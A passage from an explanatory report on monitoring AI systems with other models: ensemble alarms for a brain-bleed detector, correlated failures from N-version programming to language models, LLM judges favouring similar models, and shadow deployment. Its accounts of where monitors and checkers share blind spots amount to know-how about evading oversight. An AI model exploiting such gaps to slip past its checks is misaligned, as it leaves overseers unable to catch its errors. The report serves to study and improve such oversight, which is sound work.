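Only red counts as an alarm. A scan that the product passed as clean turns red only if all five networks find a bleed. Radiologists advised on these thresholds, and the researchers also looked at how accurate the product was at each level of agreement. They describe only one set of test scans, so they probably chose the thresholds on the same scans they used to measure the results. The monitor may do somewhat worse on new scans.

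The preprint doesn't give the number of red scans, but its percentages are detailed enough to estimate it. The alarm seems to catch about 100 of the 532 missed bleeds and about 19 of the 60 wrongly marked scans.

| | Flag any disagreement | Flag red scans only (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 454 of 592 (77%) | About 120 of 592 (20%) |
| Correct results flagged | 848 of 2,327 (36%) | About 65 of 2,327 (3%) |
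| Flag precision | 35% | About 65% |

Switching from one rule to the other cuts false flags by more than 90% and caught errors by almost 75%. More than half of the product's errors fall in the yellow group, which gives the doctor no reason to be more careful than usual. A hospital that installs the three-colour display will get a much lower catch rate than the reported 77%.

Stanford Medicine writes that doctors can have high confidence if a majority of the networks agree with the product. The researchers tested a stricter rule, in which only unanimous agreement turns a result green.

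The reliability of a green result also depends on whether the product reported a bleed. The product was wrong in 21 of 653 cases (3%) when all five networks agreed that there was a bleed, and in 117 of 964 (12%) when all five agreed that there was none. The second figure is high partly because 45% of the test scans contained a bleed, far more than in normal practice. If only 5% did, about 0.9% of green "no bleed" results would be wrong, less than half the rate of about 2.2% for all "no bleed" results.

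### Alarms where bleeds are common and where they are rare

To see how the monitor would perform in different parts of a hospital, Fang and colleagues resampled the test scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% of them contained a bleed. For each kind of result, they assumed that a radiologist would recheck every red scan and always read it correctly. They compared the relative improvement in accuracy with the share of scans that raised a false alarm.

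The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published percentages and the counts above.

| Scans with a bleed | Product's result | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms, as a share of all scans | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | Errors not flagged per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 18 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 98 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 22 |
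| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 49 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 24 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 16 |

The 38% gain is relative. When only 5% of scans contain a bleed, the product is right about 46% of the scans it marks, and the gain raises this to about 63%. That is a large improvement, but more than a third of the marks are still wrong. The gain applies to images that the product marked, rightly or wrongly, although Stanford Medicine describes it as applying to images that contain a bleed.

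Fang and colleagues conclude that alarms on marked scans are worthwhile at all three levels, but alarms on unmarked scans are worthwhile only at 30%. For unmarked scans, the gain and the false alarms are about equal at 15%, and the false alarms are more than three times as large as the gain at 5%.

Their comparison has a weakness because it uses percentages with different bases. The gain is relative to the product's accuracy on one kind of result, while the false alarms are a share of all scans. On marked scans at 30%, the monitor flags 8 errors and raises 9 false alarms per 1,000 scans. On unmarked scans at 15%, it flags 11 errors and raises 13 false alarms. The ratio of flagged errors to false alarms is almost the same, but the researchers count the result on marked scans as a clear benefit and the result on unmarked scans as none.

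They also give a missed bleed no more weight than a false alarm. At 5%, the alarms on unmarked scans would lead a radiologist to look again at about 18 scans per 1,000, about 4 of which would contain a bleed that the product missed. If missing a bleed is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary second look, these alarms are worth having even where bleeds are rare. False alarms may also make doctors lose trust in the monitor, which Fang and colleagues mention but didn't measure.

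Most hospitals would probably still want a strict rule for unmarked scans. If any disagreement raised an alarm, the monitor would find about 16 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans at 5%, but it would also raise more than 410 false alarms, or about 26 for each bleed found.

At 5%, only about half of all alarms are right, so automatically reversing the product's result after each alarm would correct about 15 errors per 1,000 scans and create about 15 new ones. A radiologist who resolved each alarm correctly would remove the same 15 of about 56 errors without creating any.

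The table's rows for 5% are the best guide for emergency doctors, and those for 30% come closest to hospital wards. The preprint reports that among 8,935 scans at Stanford between July and November 2024, a bleed appeared in 35% of in-patients' scans, 9% of out-patients' and 6.5% of those from the emergency department. The Danish emergency department had a rate of 7.5%, similar to Stanford's. However, Stanford Medicine and AuntMinnie both link the 30% figure to emergency departments.

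All of these results come from stored scans, so no doctor saw the colours while treating a patient. Real radiologists won't correct every error that a monitor points out. Stanford HAI's policy brief also reports that the monitor's performance differs by patients' gender, age and race, perhaps because some groups are rare in the training scans. The brief doesn't give the size of the differences or identify the groups for which the monitor performs worse, and a hospital would need to know both before relying on a green light.

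### How many networks, and how many labelled scans?

A hospital building such a monitor for another task has to decide how many models to train and how much data to label. Fang and colleagues varied both and scored each version by the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against flag precision at every alarm threshold, so the score doesn't depend on choosing one threshold. A second, similar score measured how well the monitor recognises correct results.

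The ensemble got better at catching errors as it grew from one network to four, then levelled off. It kept getting better at recognising correct results up to five networks, the most the researchers tried. They recommend starting with four or five.

More training data also helped, but with diminishing returns. The benefit fades at about 10,000 scans according to the preprint, but at about a quarter of the full set, or 4,592 scans, according to Stanford HAI and AuntMinnie. A hospital should therefore expect to need 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples for each new task. Language models could extract the labels from existing reports, as the researchers suggest, but have been unreliable at this in some tests.

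When only 5% of the scans contained a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did best, outperforming larger networks trained on more data. Fang and colleagues think, but didn't test, that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training set, in which 41% of scans contained a bleed. Still, a clinic with few positive cases should compare a small monitor with a large one on its own mix of patients before paying for the larger one.

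The researchers also examined what makes the networks agree. Radiologists labelled 281 scans in detail, and the researchers used a statistical method called Shapley analysis to estimate how much each feature contributed to full agreement. For scans with a bleed, the volume of blood mattered most, and larger bleeds produced more agreement. For scans without one, the most important features were brain size, the patient's age and how far the head was rotated in the image. Features that resembled a bleed, such as calcium deposits or tumours, lowered agreement.

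So the level of agreement largely measures how obvious a case is. That helps direct attention, because product errors are concentrated among the harder cases. But a doctor could often recognize a large bleed without help, and the green light adds little there. Agreement would be most useful on scans that look easy to a doctor but are hard for the networks, or the other way round, and the study doesn't show how common those are.

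### Watching several products month by month

A hospital without the staff to train its own networks could buy competing products and compare them with the one it uses. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, tried this with three commercial products that look for consolidation, an area of the lung where fluid or other material has replaced the air. The researchers, who work for the company CARPL.ai, used 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic, taken between August 2019 and June 2020.

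For each period, they compared how each product's scores were distributed across all patients, rather than the products' answers on each X-ray. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as the distributions differ more. They treated values up to 0.2 as acceptable.

| Period | Products 1 and 2 | Products 1 and 3 | Products 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
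| August to October 2019 | 0.116 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| May 2020 | 0.112 | 0.515 | 0.568 |
| June 2020, in the first wave of COVID-19 | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.228 |

Until June 2020, the first two products gave similar results and the third differed from both. After that, the first two agreed less with each other, while the third agreed much more with them. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that the third product had been marking too many X-rays all along, and that its marks were right more often once COVID-19 had made consolidation common. If so, the closer agreement need not mean that the product improved, since it could have occurred without any change to the product.

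This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no true labels to test it. The figures also don't show which product was at fault when the first two diverged. When such an alarm goes off, management knows that something has changed and that it's time to have experts label some cases.

Comparing distributions also loses information that the Stanford monitor keeps. If two products each mark 10 X-rays out of the same 100, their rates are identical, even if they mark entirely different patients and so disagree on 20. A hospital that already has both products' answers for every image should compare them image by image, which costs nothing extra. Getting those answers does add to the bill, because the vendors in this study charged for each image. Running two comparison products alongside the primary one would roughly triple the bill if all three charged the same.

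### Estimating accuracy without labels

Besides an alarm, management would like to know how accurate the primary system is this month without paying experts to label scans. Under some conditions, disagreement between models can provide an estimate.

Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks with the same architecture and compared their answers on new images. The rate at which the networks disagreed was close to their error rate. This was not guaranteed, because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never make a mistake on the same image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, networks trained on separate data had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting values had an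 error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%.

The explanation lies in calibration. Take a yes-or-no task and imagine a very large number of networks that come from the same training procedure. Consider all the scans on which a share *q* of these networks find a bleed. If we pick two networks at random, the probability that one finds a bleed and the other doesn't is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

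Now suppose the ensemble is calibrated, so that a share *q* of these scans really do contain a bleed. A randomly chosen network misses the bleed in a share 1 − *q* of those cases, and it wrongly finds one in a share *q* of the rest. Its error rate is therefore

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*),

exactly the same as the disagreement rate. If 80% of the networks find a bleed, for example, both rates are 32%. Since this holds for every value of *q*, it holds for all the scans together.

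The argument fails when the networks are confidently wrong together. On 964 of the Stanford scans, all five monitoring networks agreed with the product that there was no bleed, but 117 of those scans contained a bleed. The proof doesn't apply here because the five networks and the product don't come from one training procedure, but the result still shows how far off an estimate based on disagreement could be.

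Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, which defeats the purpose of a method that works without them. They think calibration is a fairly safe assumption when new data resemble the training data, but a hospital mainly wants to know about accuracy when something has changed. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, repeated the work and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. The estimate may therefore become unreliable when management most needs it.

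The method also needs a second training run of the same system, which only the developer can produce. A hospital therefore can't use the method on its own, but a developer could offer this as a service to its customers.

#### Agreement on the line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses models with different architectures and requires labels for the original data but not for the new data.

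Earlier research had found that if you plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line tells you how accurate a model will be on the new data, but drawing it requires labels for those data. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement between pairs of models in the same way, which needs no labels. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. The agreement line can therefore stand in for the accuracy line:

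Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *b*.

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the points fit a straight line better. The slope *a* and the constant *b* come from the agreements.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreements gave *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. A model with 95% accuracy on the original photographs should therefore have about 88.6% on the new ones. The line through the true accuracies, which requires labels, gives 87.9%. A more elaborate version also uses the individual model's agreement with each of the others and needs at least three models.

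The table shows how far this version's estimates were from the true accuracy, on average, and how far off the agreement rate was when used as the estimate. R² measures how well the agreements fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | Fit of the agreements (R²) | Average error of the line method, in percentage points | Average error of plain agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
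| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 photographs | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Images of tumour tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Photographs from wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

The line method was better on every row. Unlike with other methods, users can also tell from a poor fit, without any labels, that the estimate may be unreliable. This check would have worked for the tumour and wildlife images. It would have missed the problem with CIFAR-10.2, where the fit was excellent but the agreement line had a slightly different slope from the accuracy line. For older techniques such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, the two lines don't match, so a bank that scores loans with random forests couldn't use the method.

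A hospital with one commercial bleed detector and five monitoring networks would have enough models. It would also need labelled scans from an initial period, and it would have to assume that the detector is a neural network, since the vendor doesn't disclose the design. It is unknown whether the agreements would lie on a line for head scans. The poor result for tumour tissue, the only medical images in the table, isn't encouraging.

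Even a fairly good estimate might not be precise enough. If 5% of scans contain a bleed, the commercial product in the Stanford test would be wrong on about 5.6% of all scans. An estimate off by five percentage points couldn't distinguish a doubled error rate from one that had hardly changed. Overall accuracy also hides missed bleeds, the errors that matter most here. If the product marked every scan as clean, its accuracy at that prevalence would rise from 94.4% to 95%.

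## Why systems make the same mistakes

An ensemble can't flag an error that all its members share, and an accuracy estimate based on disagreement will be too high if such errors are common. A checker's accuracy doesn't show how many of the primary system's errors it also makes.

Suppose a primary system gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a checker that redoes each case also gets 5% wrong. In 10,000 decisions, the primary system makes 500 errors. If the checker's errors are unrelated to these, it gets 25 of the 500 cases wrong too and catches the other 475, or 95%. If the checker is still 95% accurate but fails on exactly the same 500 cases, it catches none of the errors.

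A less accurate checker can therefore catch more errors than a more accurate one if its own errors overlap less with the primary system's. The blind reviewer in the earlier example got 10% of cases wrong but still caught 90% of the primary system's errors, because its own errors were unrelated to them.

### Hard cases and joint failure

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write their own version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a majority vote decides the output. With two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe response instead. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. The method appealed to engineers because, if versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is the product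 of their separate chances, which is tiny for good programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic, even if the teams never communicate. Imagine all the systems that teams might build for a task, and let θ be the share of them that would fail on a particular case. θ measures how difficult the case is. If we pick two of these systems at random, the chance that both fail on that case is θ × θ. Averaging over all the cases that occur in use gives

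P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The average error rate of a single system is *p* = E[θ]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − *p*², and therefore

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ).

If two systems each failed with average probability *p*, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case with probability *p*². The variance in difficulty across cases adds to this probability. Unless all cases are equally difficult, the two systems therefore fail together more often than independence predicts.

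Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 41% error rate. The average error rate is still 5%.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Primary system wrong | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Both systems wrong | about 1 | about 168 | 169 |
| Catch rate | 99% | 59% | 66% |

Both systems fail in 1.69% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent, so the second system catches 66% of the first's errors instead of 95%. Neither system copied the other, and their errors are unrelated within each group of cases. They fail together more often only because both are likely to fail on the hard cases.

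Shared errors also make voting less effective. With these numbers, a majority vote of three systems would be wrong in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5% for a single system and 0.7% for three systems if their errors were independent. On a case that more than half of all possible systems get wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The formula describes an average over randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair may share more errors or fewer. It also assumes that both systems come from the same population, which need not be true if an organisation deliberately builds its checker in a different way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this situation. Each method of building a system now has its own difficulty for each case, θ₁ or θ₂, and the chance of joint failure becomes

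E[θ₁θ₂] = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, but it can also be negative. Suppose both methods have a 5% error rate as above, but their hard cases are two separate groups, each 10% of the total. The two systems then fail together on only 0.09% of cases, and the catch rate is 98%, higher than the 95% for independent systems. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberate diversity could in theory do better than independence in this way. For that, an organisation has to find a method whose hard cases are different, and building the checker differently doesn't ensure this.

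### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

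The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had already tested heavily. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of those cases.

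Their counts also show that a program's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a checker. Program 8 failed 323 times. The table shows how many of these failures five of the Irvine programs would have caught, assuming that two programs failing on the same case give the same wrong output.

| Checker | Its own failures in a million cases | Failures shared with program 8 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
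| Program 25 | 97 | 94 | 71% |
| Program 12 | 427 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Program 26 | 883 | 110 | 66% |
| Program 20 | 936 | 323 | 0% |
| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 89% |

Program 20 was right 99.9% of the time but failed on every case that program 8 got wrong. Program 22, the least reliable of the 27 programs, would have caught 89% of program 8's failures.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis all of these shared faults occurred at both universities.

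The result started a long dispute. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the task too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams each used a different programming language. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

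In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics should compare failures rather than faults. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms and so left little room for real diversity. They cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly himself took part, whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) later published that work as *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*.

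The reply is one side's account, but its statistical point is sound, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame the shared failures on a careless process. The critics' objection about scale was stronger, since all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and never claimed that extra versions were useless. A single program in their experiment failed about 700 times per million cases on average. A vote of three reduced that to about 40, which is a large improvement even though it would have been about one if the programs had failed independently.

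*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), likewise found clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement about its size. Cost long limited the use of N-version programming, since each version needs its own developers. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are now experimenting with many versions again because language models write code cheaply. Those versions will fail independently only if the language models that write them make independent mistakes.

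### When language models choose the same wrong answer

On a yes-or-no task, two systems that are both wrong must agree. With more possible answers they may be wrong in different ways, and the disagreement still raises a flag. The catch rate is then

1 − *s* × *a*,

where *s* is the share of the primary system's errors on which the checker is wrong too, and *a* is how often the two then give the same answer.

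*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured *a*, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the Helm dataset, which has 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, *a* averaged 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% at random. If a checker is wrong on half of the primary system's errors, and an error is caught whenever their answers differ, the checker catches 70% of the errors when *a* is 60%. It would catch 83% at Helm's random rate.

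More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which are no longer current. If the trend has continued, today's models may agree on their errors more often.

The value of *a* is even higher on a benchmark of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models ranged from older ones such as Command R and Llama 3.3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

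The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, but this only partly explains the result. The vote did better than the models' average of about 75% and beat 11 of the 15. It lost to Gemini partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, from which the researchers infer that the group "knows" nearly all the answers. But each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't show that a better way of combining the models could recover the right answers.

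Some shared errors come from the test rather than the models. All 15 models missed five of the questions, at least one of which asked about a document they hadn't received. Another hard question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The answer key can also be wrong, in which case good models may agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error.

### Similar models as judges

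Counting how often two models agree exaggerates the similarity of accurate ones, because they agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If they are right in shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ of cases, and each question has *k* options, it is

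*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and a negative value means they are less alike.

For a yes-or-no task on which both systems have error rate *p*, CAPA leads directly to the catch rate. If each system gives a plain yes or no, the chance of joint failure is *p*² + κ*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the share of the primary system's errors that the checker shares, and so

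catch rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − κ).

In the example with easy and hard cases, κ is 0.30 and the catch rate is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66% as before. When errors are rare, the catch rate is close to 1 − κ, so similarity matters much more than a further gain in the checker's accuracy.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

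For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order and scored both much too high. All nine judges belong to the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, which newer models have since replaced.

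Kim and colleagues explain that such inflated scores arise because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In their tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. They underrated more accurate models because a judge can't mark an answer as correct if it wrongly assesses it as false. An organisation that uses an older, cheaper model to check a newer one should therefore expect many false flags as well as missed errors.

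### Forecasts and a different kind of judge

Many systems give a probability instead of an answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training were left out.

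That goes too far, because the measure itself produces high correlations. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be 50 percentage points too low whenever an event happened and 50 too high whenever it didn't. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects outcomes that were hard for anyone to foresee. Spiro puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, perhaps on easier questions. The models, which are no longer current, did clearly worse than the Metaculus community on the same questions, so they evidently shared some avoidable errors too.

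The best evidence on current models comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The study compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared the grades with human ones.

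The researchers then looked at the cases on which a decision model was most confident and wrong, 12 from each of seven sets of texts. The language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Some agreement is expected, for instance because all the judges may grade more strictly than people do. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human grade, which came to 50%. For the Decider, agreement was 86.5% and the baseline was 48%.

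The language models would thus have disagreed with only 4% of Jev's most confident errors. These errors matter because many organisations send only uncertain decisions to a second system. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this arrangement with Jev deciding first, it saved money, but accuracy was never more than 2.7 percentage points above the best single judge's. Even that figure assumes an ideal threshold for passing cases on.

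Some of these errors are debatable. In the sets that several people graded, the graders disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the models may have agreed on a defensible grade. The 96% figure also comes from a deliberately chosen group of errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated its grade more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points in six of the seven sets and by 9 points in the seventh.

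### Ways to make a checker different

Choosing a checker from another developer is the easiest remedy, and it brings a small gain on average. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy and, where known, architecture. Switching developers matters more for closely related models, such as two Llama models that gave the same answer on 97% of their shared errors. In the Colombian test, models grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

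Separate training data also helps slightly. In the earlier experiment with small photographs, it raised the disagreement between networks by about four percentage points. Buyers of commercial models can rarely arrange this, because vendors don't disclose their training data and models can be linked in less obvious ways. The Decider builds on a Qwen model, but its released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as Luna, to label artificial examples, which may explain some of its agreement with Luna.

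The results for Jev show that a different design isn't enough on its own to prevent shared mistakes. Letting the language models reason for longer didn't help, as they repeated 97% of Jev's confident errors, and neither did using the vendors' more expensive models, which repeated 95%.

A checker with another kind of input has, in principle, a better chance of catching the primary system's mistakes, because a case can be hard to judge from one source and easy from another. Even a better model could not answer a question about a document it never received, but a checker with the document might. A bleed detector uses only the scan, while the radiologist's report also reflects the patient's history. None of the studies above measured how much a second source adds. To do so, researchers would need to compare two otherwise similar checkers, one with the primary system's input and one with a different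 input.

Rule-based checks can avoid a model's blind spots entirely, but only for errors that someone has thought to write a rule for. A few lines of code could spot an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)", which several stages of expert review had missed. Manrique and colleagues also found that only about half of the legal provisions cited by the models were correct, and that some didn't exist. Looking each one up in an official register would expose the invented ones, however many models had agreed on them, but would not catch a real provision that doesn't apply to the case. The researchers didn't test such a check, so its overall catch rate is unknown.

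The evidence is weakest for an adversarial reviewer, a model instructed to argue that the primary system is wrong. This instruction will probably make the reviewer flag more decisions, which usually catches more errors. The quick stage of Anthropic's command reviewer, which was instructed to err towards blocking, missed fewer dangerous actions than the careful stage but blocked about twenty times as many harmless ones. This difference reflects a stricter threshold and doesn't prove that the two stages have different blind spots. A fair test would compare an adversarial and a neutral reviewer at the same false-flag rate.

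So the measured gains, from another developer and from separate training data, are modest, and the remedies that might do more remain largely untested.

### Measuring the catch rate

Even so, a checker that shares a third of the primary system's errors still catches the other two thirds. In the Stanford test on brain scans, at least one of the five networks disagreed with the product on 454 of its errors, although all five missed the same 138 errors. To judge whether a checker is worth its cost, an organisation has to measure how many errors the checker catches in the organisation's own work.

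The direct way to measure a checker's catch rate is to run it on decisions known to be wrong and count how many it flags. The result will be too high if the checker helped to find those errors. Custom complaints are also a poor source if people mostly notice obvious mistakes. In the earlier example, the checker catches 99% of errors on easy cases and 59% on hard ones. A test set with equal numbers of both would give a catch rate of 79%, although the true rate is 66%.

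Measuring a checker's catch rate also takes a fair number of errors. If a checker catches 80 of 100 errors, its true catch rate is plausibly between 71% and 87%. If it catches 16 of 20, the range is 58% to 92%. When the primary system gets 2% of decisions wrong, experts would have to label about 5,000 randomly sampled cases to find 100 errors.

An organisation can save work by labelling every case on which the two systems disagree and only a random sample of the rest. In the example of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the systems disagree on 662, and labelling those cases reveals the 331 errors that the checker caught. The other 9,338 cases contain 169 errors that both systems made. If experts label 1,000 of these cases and find 18 errors, they can estimate a total of about 168 shared errors. The estimated catch rate is then 331 / (331 + 168), or 66%, with a plausible range of roughly 56% to 76%.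 This takes 1,662 labels instead of 10,000. An organisation that labels only the disagreements would never find a shared error and could believe that its checker catches everything.

The same labels can help it choose between checkers. A second checker is worth adding if it catches errors the first one misses, even if its catch rate is lower. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program 12 or program 22 would have been a better checker for program 8 than program 25, even though program 25 was more reliable than both.

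This method can't measure very rare failures, because there will never be enough of them to count. US aviation rules, for example, in practice allow critical aircraft systems no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at failure rates this low.

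The measurement is feasible for more ordinary error rates, but it applies only to the pair of systems tested. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of model and judge against true answers. An organisation should repeat the measurement whenever it updates either system, because an upgrade that makes both more accurate may also make their remaining errors more alike.

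## Running a second system in shadow

An organisation can compare two systems' errors only if both have answered the same cases. In shadow deployment, both systems process live cases as they arrive, but only the primary system's decisions take effect.

### From a live case to a comparison

Suppose a hospital wants to try a rival bleed detector in shadow. When a scan leaves the scanner, software sends it to the current product as usual and puts a copy in a queue for the rival, so the current product never has to wait if the rival is slow or crashes. The copy should contain exactly what the current product received. If the rival takes the scan from the archive an hour later, after a technician has corrected the file, the two products will have analyzed different inputs.

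The shadow system runs as it would in real use, except that the hospital blocks its side effects, meaning anything it does besides returning an answer. For example, a bleed detector may move a scan to the top of a radiologist's worklist, and a lending system may order a credit report that leaves a mark on the applicant's file. Engineers can give the shadow system read-only access to shared data and replace any function that sends, pays or changes something with a stand-in that only records the request.

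The log needs to record the case number, the rival's answer and the time it took. It should include crashes and late answers, since dropping them would make an unreliable product look more reliable. It also has to identify the exact version that ran. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a version as the combination of code, data, data-preparation steps, model weights, prompt and computing environment, because a change in any of these can change the answers.

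Once the true answers are available, perhaps weeks later, the hospital matches them by case number to both products' results. It can then count each product's errors and decide whether to switch, stay or collect more cases. Some outcomes never become available, such as whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid.

### Trying out a candidate, or keeping a challenger

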